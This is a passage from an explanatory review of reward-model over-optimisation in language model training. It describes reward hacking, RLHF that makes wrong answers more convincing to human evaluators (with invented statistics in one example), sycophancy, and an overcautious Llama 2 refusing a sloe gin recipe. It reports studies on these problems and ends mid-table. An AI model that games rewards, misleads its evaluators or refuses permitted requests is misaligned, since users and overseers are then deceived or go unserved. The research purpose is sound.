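More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the same ones did not. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

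A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It limited how far the generator moved from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. It did raise the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can help stop the generator near its highest gold score but can't increase that maximum.

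They attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the generator drifts away from the kind of text the proxy learned to judge.

### What a gold model can't measure

One of the questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy reward model with 12 million parameters picked answers to it from increasing numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
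|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado, described as a swirling cloud | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appears with ten candidates, and then fluent wrong answers with higher proxy scores replace it. This matches the claim, but the example is a single riddle scored by a very small reward model, and the paper doesn't count true and false answers across its questions.

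The last row also shows a weakness of the method. The gold model itself scores the pothole above the sponge, so by this measure the wrong answer is an improvement. The curves show how far a generator drifts from what the gold model rewards, which may differ from the truth. If labellers tend to believe a certain kind of plausible error, a gold model trained on their choices will probably reward it too.

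Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. They also warn that real reward models and the gold model may have related errors. The true peak for accuracy could therefore come earlier than the curves show.

Some newer methods train the generator directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning accurately described how often GPT-4 preferred the generators' output to human-written answers. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

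### Length, the best-documented spurious feature

People often prefer longer answers, sometimes for good reasons, and reward models can exaggerate this preference. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, with human choices between them. Stack Exchange contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains machine-written conversations in which one reply was meant to be worse.

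| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer output won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length in tokens, before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
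| Win rate over the starting model, length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped outputs whose lengths differed by no more than 20 tokens and compared scores within each group. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain disappeared. They then replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded outputs close to a target length, and it did about as well on all three datasets.

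A reward model can turn a weak preference in its training data into a strong one in its scores. Suppose people choose the answer that is 50 tokens longer 60% of the time, and the reward model learns nothing else. The score difference that best fits these choices is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the score keeps rising at the same rate, an answer that is 500 tokens longer scores 4.1 higher, even if nobody compared answers that far apart in length. That difference corresponds to a predicted 98% chance that people will prefer the longer answer.

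Singhal and colleagues found direct evidence of such overconfidence in real preference data, with output length as the spurious cue. For most training pairs, the reward models had low confidence about which output was better. They were confident mainly about pairs in which the preferred output was the longer one. In the overwhelming majority of their confident errors, they had scored the longer output higher.

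The win rates need some caution because language models judged the outputs in place of people and may be biased towards longer answers. Length also can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, answers from the generator trained with the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight outputs from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty stopped the generator from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead.

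The longer answers weren't checked for truth. A longer answer usually makes more claims, so it can contain more false ones even if the generator is just as reliable. If 90% of claims are true, an answer with 5 claims contains 0.5 false ones on average, and an answer with 12 contains 1.2. The extra false claims would harm readers, but they wouldn't mean that the generator had become less accurate.

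No remedy worked on all three datasets. Balancing the data so that longer outputs won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On Stack Exchange, the same remedy produced answers shorter than the starting model's, and they beat those from standard training 57% of the time. The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms found that a length correction didn't solve over-optimisation and might make it worse. Penalising length may just lead the model to optimise another feature, such as confident wording.

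By 2025, evaluations that control for response length had become common, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). They make comparisons between models fairer but don't change what a reward model has learned.

### Ensembles can't remove shared errors

One way to make a score harder to exploit is to average several reward models. Suppose model $i$ gives an output its true quality $r^*$ plus an error $b$ that all the models share and an error $e_i$ of its own. The average of $k$ models is

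$$\bar r = r^* + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

If the individual errors are independent, averaging $k$ models divides their variance by $k$ but leaves $b$ unchanged.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles the models shared the same pretraining, and in others they came from separate pretraining runs. The models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time.

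Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In one test, reward models were used to select one of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model was used to compare the selected summary with the starting model's. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. In reinforcement learning, separately pretrained ensembles also led to over-optimisation least often. However, evaluation with a language model that hadn't been trained on the preference data showed more over-optimisation than evaluation with the larger reward model, so the win rates above are probably too high.

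The reward model ensembles didn't prevent patterns that all their members rewarded. About 8% of the helpful answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training roughly 50% of answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. None of these changes is itself a false statement, and the last may even reduce errors, though it also removes useful detail.

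Theory published since then supports this result. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding unbiased reward models brings the optimised generator closer to the one that optimising for real quality would produce. If the models share a bias, the generator instead approaches the one that is optimal for their biased average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that differences in pretraining don't eliminate shared failures. Ensembles should therefore help against falsehoods that only some of the reward models overrate, but much less against those that labellers often miss, because every model learns from the same labels.

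### Training on the reward model's mistakes

Another approach is to search for text that a reward model overrates and then retrain the model on it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a generator to find such text by looking for disagreement between two reward models:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)\big] \quad \text{while } R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

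$R_1$ is the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is the comparison model. $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers, and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. The search therefore looks for answers that $R_1$ scores above average and $R_2$ scores very low. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one of which had 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and others with random text in the middle.

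The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected examples, each paired with an ordinary answer, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning with the repaired models could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared, and it produced better generators. Of the repairs tested since 2025, this one provides the clearest evidence that the peak can move.

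Searching for answers on which two reward models disagree may help less with fluent falsehoods. If both models overrate the same plausible error, their scores differ little and the search is unlikely to find it. Disagreement was also a poor guide to the quality of normal answers, where its correlation with the gold score was only −0.05, compared with −0.70 on adversarial ones. A well-written answer with a wrong date is probably much more like a normal answer than an adversarial one full of random text.

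Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, search for a reward model's mistakes without using a second reward model. They train a generator on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers, and steer it word by word towards bad answers that the reward model scores highly. The steering also favours words to which the generator assigns high probability, which keeps the text readable. In principle this could uncover fluent errors that two reward models share. But their tests of the repaired model used padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelling in answers from safety datasets, so the tests don't show whether it became better at recognising false claims.

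A more robust reward model can also lead to less drift. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training and used the resulting reward models to train Llama generators with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. These generators tended to stay closer to their starting models than generators trained with ordinary reward models, and the 8-billion-parameter versions also did better in preference tests. The version trained with the most heavily hardened reward model won 57.7% of comparisons with its starting model and lost 37.3%. These tests measured overall preference, so a persuasive wrong answer could still count as a win.

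## Confident and persuasive errors after preference training, since 2022

A reward model learns to predict the choices people make, including the mistaken ones. If raters often miss false statements that sound confident, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score those statements too highly.

### How a confident tone earns reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much tone affects raters. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. Crowd workers then marked whether each text contained a factual error, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked about 300 of the texts more carefully themselves.

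| Style | Factual errors, according to crowd workers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of the three styles, the crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. With only about 60 checked texts per style, the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three texts, which is weak evidence that assertive text was less accurate than ordinary text. The gap between the crowd workers and the researchers is much too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample. Cautious texts may have had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

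Other raters scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the text seemed. That doesn't prove that raters reward assertiveness, since good answers may sound more assertive.

A simplified example shows how this weakness can reach the generator. Suppose raters compare a confident false answer with a cautious true one. They notice the error with probability $d$, and then always choose the true answer. When they miss the error, they choose the confident answer 70% of the time. The false answer therefore wins a share of comparisons equal to

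$$0.7\,(1 - d)$$

If raters notice 20% of errors, they prefer the false answer 56% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score the false answer $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or about 0.24, above the true one. Suppose a generator starts out writing the false answer 10% of the time and the true one 90% of the time. Fully optimising it for this reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the false answer by $e^{0.24/0.1}$, or about 11, so it then writes the false answer 55% of the time.

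Training has turned a small flaw in human judgment into a large change in the generator's output, even though the reward model correctly predicted what people would choose. If raters notice errors more than $2/7$ of the time, or about 29%, they prefer the true answer in most comparisons, and the same training makes the false one rarer.

### Errors that people accept more often

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a generator against a reward model built from human judgments.

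Both generators had 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

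They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience ten minutes to judge each program. For 250 problems per task, the evaluators judged output from before and after the training without knowing which version had produced it.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
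|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the generator got wrong both before and after training, so it shows how convincing the errors were, not how many there were.

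Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. On a question about open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator accepted the answer because of them.

The trained programming model wrote less readable code, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

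This is some of the most direct evidence that preference training can make false text more believable. The share of correct answers stayed about the same, so it isn't evidence that false answers became more common.

Haste can explain why the evaluators' error rates were high, but not by itself why those rates rose. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so three minutes allowed only a quick search, and with more time the evaluators would presumably have caught more errors. But they had the same time limit for both versions, and they used all three minutes on both. For programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds, compared with 540). Wen and colleagues also point out that developers often collect feedback from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on it.

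As a control, the researchers trained the generators on actual correctness. Correctness rose, and the evaluators accepted wrong outputs much less often than after training on the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

### A problem in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code had cut off each passage after 482 tokens. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, classified 86% to 88% of the examples as lacking enough information to choose the right answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage.

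The generator therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had almost no way to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Making its arguments more convincing was one of the few ways left for the generator to raise its score. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the generator chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models enough of the passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly, from about 52% to 50%. When they left out part of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning step must also have made a difference.

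Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. For the programs, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a less severe flaw. Wen's team told them the limited information was deliberate, since real raters can't check everything either.

That defence is reasonable for the reward model but weaker for the generator, because developers normally try to give a generator the text it is asked about. The original experiment shows that training can make errors more persuasive when the scorer can't check the answer and the generator usually can't find it. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary preference training, where a generator can often raise its score by being right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how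 strong the effect normally is.

### Reward models that score hedging too low

Reward models may respond to wording alone, whereas human raters at least have a chance to check a claim. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench, a standard set of better and worse answers to the same requests, and added random confidence ratings, which contained no information about quality. The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with a rating of 7 to 10 than with a rating of 0 to 3, even when it was one of the worse answers.

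The problem hasn't gone away. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art and one older and much weaker. They put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. For a question that a reward model can answer, they argue that its scores should follow this order:

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

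$C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $U$ the expression of uncertainty. A hedged correct answer should rank below an unhedged correct answer, because hedging makes it less useful, but above an incorrect answer.

When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models scored it above the incorrect one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the oldest model to 30.6 for the worst of the newer ones. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major ranking of reward models at the time, scored the hedged correct answer above a direct incorrect one only 46.3% of the time on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It scored a hedged incorrect answer above a direct version of the same answer only 2.4% of the time.

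Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the reward models. A reward model represents a text as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, and calculates its score from that list. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that captures hedging. They then subtracted the part of each list that lies along $\mathbf{p}$:

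$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

With scores calculated from $\mathbf{h}'$, the average loss from hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test, stayed at 70.1%.

After the repair, Skywork-Llama-8B usually favoured direct wording on MMLU questions it could answer and hedging on those it got wrong. The share of cases in which it scored direct wording higher fell from 99.7% to 65.4% on questions it could answer, and from 98.6% to 33.7% on questions it got wrong. The researchers didn't train a generator on the repaired scores, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a generator's answers.

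Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from a user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

The same kind of repair also reduced useful agreement. For one Llama-based reward model from the research institute AllenAI, agreement with users' wrong suggestions on MMLU fell from 50.0% to 36.2%. But when the reward model was wrong and the user was right, agreement fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. A user's suggestion can be good evidence about the answer, so removing all agreement from the score also removes information. A better repair would have to stop the reward model from simply deferring to users while still letting it use their suggestions as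 evidence.

### What calibration error measures

To find out whether preference training makes generators overconfident, researchers often use expected calibration error. They sort $n$ answers into groups by confidence and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\, \big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. Suppose a generator gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right, which is 70%. It gives another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The first group has a gap of 0.2 and the second has none, so the error is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.12$.

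A generator's calibration error can fall because its accuracy improves, even if its stated confidence doesn't change. If its stated confidence is always 90% and its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, the error falls from 0.30 to 0.15.

"Confidence" can mean either the probability that the generator assigns to an answer as it produces it or the confidence expressed in its text, in words or numbers. Leng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as early evidence of overconfidence after preference training. They suggest that training may have concentrated the probabilities on fewer answers.

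Preference training can make a generator's answers more accurate while making its probabilities less calibrated. Suppose that on many questions a generator gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and each is right that often. A reward model then scores the more probable answer 0.5 higher every time. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best generator under the penalised objective gives that answer a probability of about 97%. Its answers are now right 69% of the time instead of 58%, because it chooses the better option more often. But the answer it gives a probability of 97% is still right only 70% of the time.

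### Confidence before and after training

Leng and colleagues used six sets of questions to compare the confidence models stated before and after preference training. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10, either straight after its answer or after reasoning step by step. The table shows the results without step-by-step reasoning for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The last column gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

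| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| Preference training with requests for confidence ratings | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| With a retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| With adjusted reward scores | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

Leng and colleagues report mixed figures on how ordinary preference training affected calibration, although they conclude that it made calibration worse. For Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B, it rose in some comparisons and fell in others, usually by a small amount.

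The improvement for Llama3-8B seems to come from better accuracy rather than lower stated confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this estimate, preference training raised Llama3-8B's average stated confidence in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points, but usually raised its accuracy by more.

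The third row of the table is better evidence that the generator picks up the reward model's bias. In this version, a quarter of the single-turn training requests asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model could score the rating along with the answer. By the same estimate, the generator's average confidence on CommonsenseQA was 99.7%, up from 92.6% before preference training. Its ratings became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

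The last two rows show two remedies. The first retrains the reward model on copies of each answer with high and low ratings. It minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^+, \text{high}) - r(y^+, \text{low})\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(r(y^-, \text{low}) - r(y^-, \text{high})\big)$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are again the preferred and the rejected answer. This teaches the reward model to give a higher score for confidence in good answers and a lower score for confidence in bad ones.

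The second remedy leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to an answer that scores 1 point above average and subtracts 0.8 points from one that scores 1 point below.

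Both remedies lowered calibration error on CommonsenseQA with little change in accuracy. Neither made the ratings much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so most of the gain came from lower confidence overall. The remedies also don't use the true answers, so if the reward model overrates a believable false answer, the adjustment gives the generator an extra reward for stating it with high confidence.

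### When a length penalty makes a model overconfident

Correcting one bias can make another worse. In May 2026, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed this with a penalty for long answers, a common response to the length bias of reward models. They trained a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, the same reward model that had penalised hedging so heavily. The modified reward was

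$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, \frac{n_{\text{tok}}}{100}$$

where $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer. They tried $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Right answer given higher confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
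| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident, made that confidence less informative, and lowered accuracy on open questions by 15 percentage points. Accuracy didn't change on MMLU, where the model only had to choose from a list. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy on open questions stayed at their starting levels.

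Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. A reward model may overrate several features, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. If training penalises one of them, the generator can still raise its score by relying more on the others. Hedging is easy to cut because it adds words and this reward model already scores it low. At $\lambda = 8$, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points, in addition to whatever the reward model takes off.

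This explains the rise in confidence better than the much larger fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave out reasoning or details that help the model answer an open question correctly. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and it covers only one small generator and one reward model. Its result is still close to the original claim, because changing the reward made answers both less accurate and more confident.

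A length penalty might also encourage models to agree with users, because responses that agree can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

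Testing a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers won't reveal bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same repair, with the same test results, can have four outcomes depending only on the starting generator: the bias may disappear, it may move to another feature while quality rises, it may move while quality stagnates or falls, or the repair may simply make the answers worse. Even someone who knew the true quality of every answer in the test couldn't use it to tell which outcome to expect.

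Developers therefore need to optimise a generator for the repaired score, then measure several biases in its text at once. None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out one bias replacing another. They recommend checking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, though optimisation pressure could still shift to a feature that nobody measures.

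### Preference training that rewards caution

Preference training doesn't always favour confident answers. Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave good scores to Cohere's Command 52B, although its answers sounded less assertive than those of Llama 2 13B Chat at the same level of quality. This shows that people can like modest answers. Both models were trained on human preference data, but they differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show which part of the training made Command more modest.

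Preference training may also have taught Llama 2 an unhelpful kind of caution. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, it warned that this might be illegal and advised against trying. A generator can learn this caution about possible harm without getting any better at identifying questions it can't answer correctly.

More recent experiments by Lamparth and colleagues provide better evidence. In their runs without a length penalty, 600 steps of training on a reward model strongly biased against hedging did not raise stated confidence or lower accuracy. The starting model had already been trained as a chatbot, so it may have picked up some overconfidence earlier.

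Leng and colleagues used preference training to reduce overconfidence, adjusting the scores so that Llama3-8B was rewarded for stating lower confidence. This cut its calibration error on CommonsenseQA to less than a quarter of what it was before preference training. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the error fell from 0.093 to 0.032.

None of these experiments measured whether a generator learned to say "I don't know" when it should. Human ratings may discourage admitting ignorance more than they discourage hedging. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other kind of error, and much more than a factual mistake. If raters treat an admission of ignorance as a refusal, guessing will earn a better score even when the guess is probably wrong.

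Raters who check claims more carefully could change this. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, or combining several people's judgments. In the earlier example, the generator wrote the false answer 55% of the time when raters noticed 20% of errors. If they noticed half, the same training would reduce that to about 0.02%.

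## Rewards that check answers and facts, since 2023

If raters often miss false claims, a reward based on their choices can't reliably discourage such claims. A more direct approach is to have a program check the text and use the result as the reward, as Zhang and colleagues did for X-ray summaries. Generators trained this way usually make fewer of the errors the program can detect. But they may keep making the errors it misses, and may learn to leave out useful details or to guess when they should decline to answer.

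### An entailment reward for summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained news summarisers with an entailment classifier, a network that estimates the probability that an article implies a summary. The reward for a whole summary is the logarithm of that probability, combined with a KL penalty:

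$$R(x, y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) \;-\; \alpha \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The weak penalty used $\alpha = 0.1$ and the strong one $\alpha = 0.2$. By the tilt formula, the best generator multiplies each summary's original probability by $P(\text{entailed})^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, which is the 9th power for the weak penalty and the 4th for the strong one. Suppose the classifier assigns one summary a 90% probability of being supported and another 50%. The ratio of the first summary's probability to the second's then grows by a factor of about 200 with the weak penalty and about 10 with the strong one.

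The articles came from XSum, the BBC dataset whose reference sentences often contain unsupported details. Human raters judged summaries of 100 articles, with three raters for each summary, and had to answer "no" if they saw even a slight fault.

| Training | Classifier accepts | Raters find supported | Raters find salient | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
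| Likelihood, on references the classifier accepts | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, strong KL penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weak KL penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

The share of summaries that raters found fully supported doubled, and 98.7% were comprehensible, compared with 99.0% before. Stronger optimisation went with more faithful text, contrary to the claim that optimisation produces fluent falsehoods. The two reward-trained versions also differed in how randomly they sampled words, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 41.8 as faithfulness improved, so a developer choosing by ROUGE would have picked the least faithful version.

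The summaries also became shorter and less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27, the summariser dropped a detail such as a place, a time or a reason. In 13, it replaced a detail with something broader, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". Raters still found the new summaries more salient, so much of the lost detail was probably wrong or unimportant.

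The smallest summariser, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to about half the length of the references. Pang's summariser had a more severe form of this problem and ended up writing two-word summaries. Models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters hardly changed length under the same settings. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model assigns lower probability to uninformative summaries, so the KL penalty on them is larger.

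### The errors a detector misses

Before training, raters rejected 72.7% of summaries as unsupported and the classifier rejected 36.1%, so at least 36.6% passed the classifier but failed with the raters. After training, the raters rejected 43.4% and the classifier 5.3%, so that share was still at least 38.1%. The errors that disappeared may have been mostly ones the classifier could detect.

The raters were much stricter than the classifier. If they also rejected nearly every summary that the classifier rejected, training removed most of the errors the classifier could detect and left the others about as common as before. The comparison is rough because the classifier judged the whole test set and the raters judged only 100 articles. The raters were also unanimous in only 60% of cases about whether a summary was supported.

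Most of the remaining errors were small, plausible additions. A majority of raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries, and 28 of these added a detail such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries. Roit and colleagues think it may have relied on facts learned in training instead of checking the article.

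An imperfect detector can therefore still be a useful target, though its errors may grow under heavier optimisation, as they did with Pang's Sudoku scorer. Copying, the shortcut that had misled earlier faithfulness scorers, wasn't a problem here, since the average copied passage grew only from 0.8 to 1.0 tokens.

Roit and colleagues also compared their method with Stiennon's preference-trained summariser on Reddit posts. The entailment classifier used as the reward accepted 94.6% of Stiennon's summaries, 94.1% of those from Roit's likelihood-trained model and 99.4% of those from the entailment-trained model. On a second automatic check, which hadn't served as a reward, the entailment-trained model scored 77.6, the likelihood-trained model 74.3 and Stiennon's 74.2. Stiennon's summaries were about 40% longer than the entailment-trained ones, which gave them more room for errors.

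### Checking the claims in a long answer

A long answer to an open question may make dozens of claims, with no single article to check them against. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using VeriScore, a method in which a language model splits an answer into separate claims and judges each one against web search results. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the search results support $F$ of them, the reward is

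$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the starting model's answer}]$$

The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are supported, and the second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer to be better than the starting model's.

Precision alone is easy to exploit. Adding a claim that has a probability $p$ of being supported changes the expected value of the first term to $(F+p)/(T+2)$, which is an improvement if

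$$p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, the threshold for including a claim is 73%. The generator therefore gains by adding a textbook fact that is 95% likely to pass, even if nobody asked about it, and by dropping a relevant claim that is 70% likely to pass.

In an early experiment, someone asked the model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

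Chen and colleagues tested different combinations of the three terms on six sets of questions. They used GPT-4o to judge how often each version's answers were better than the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
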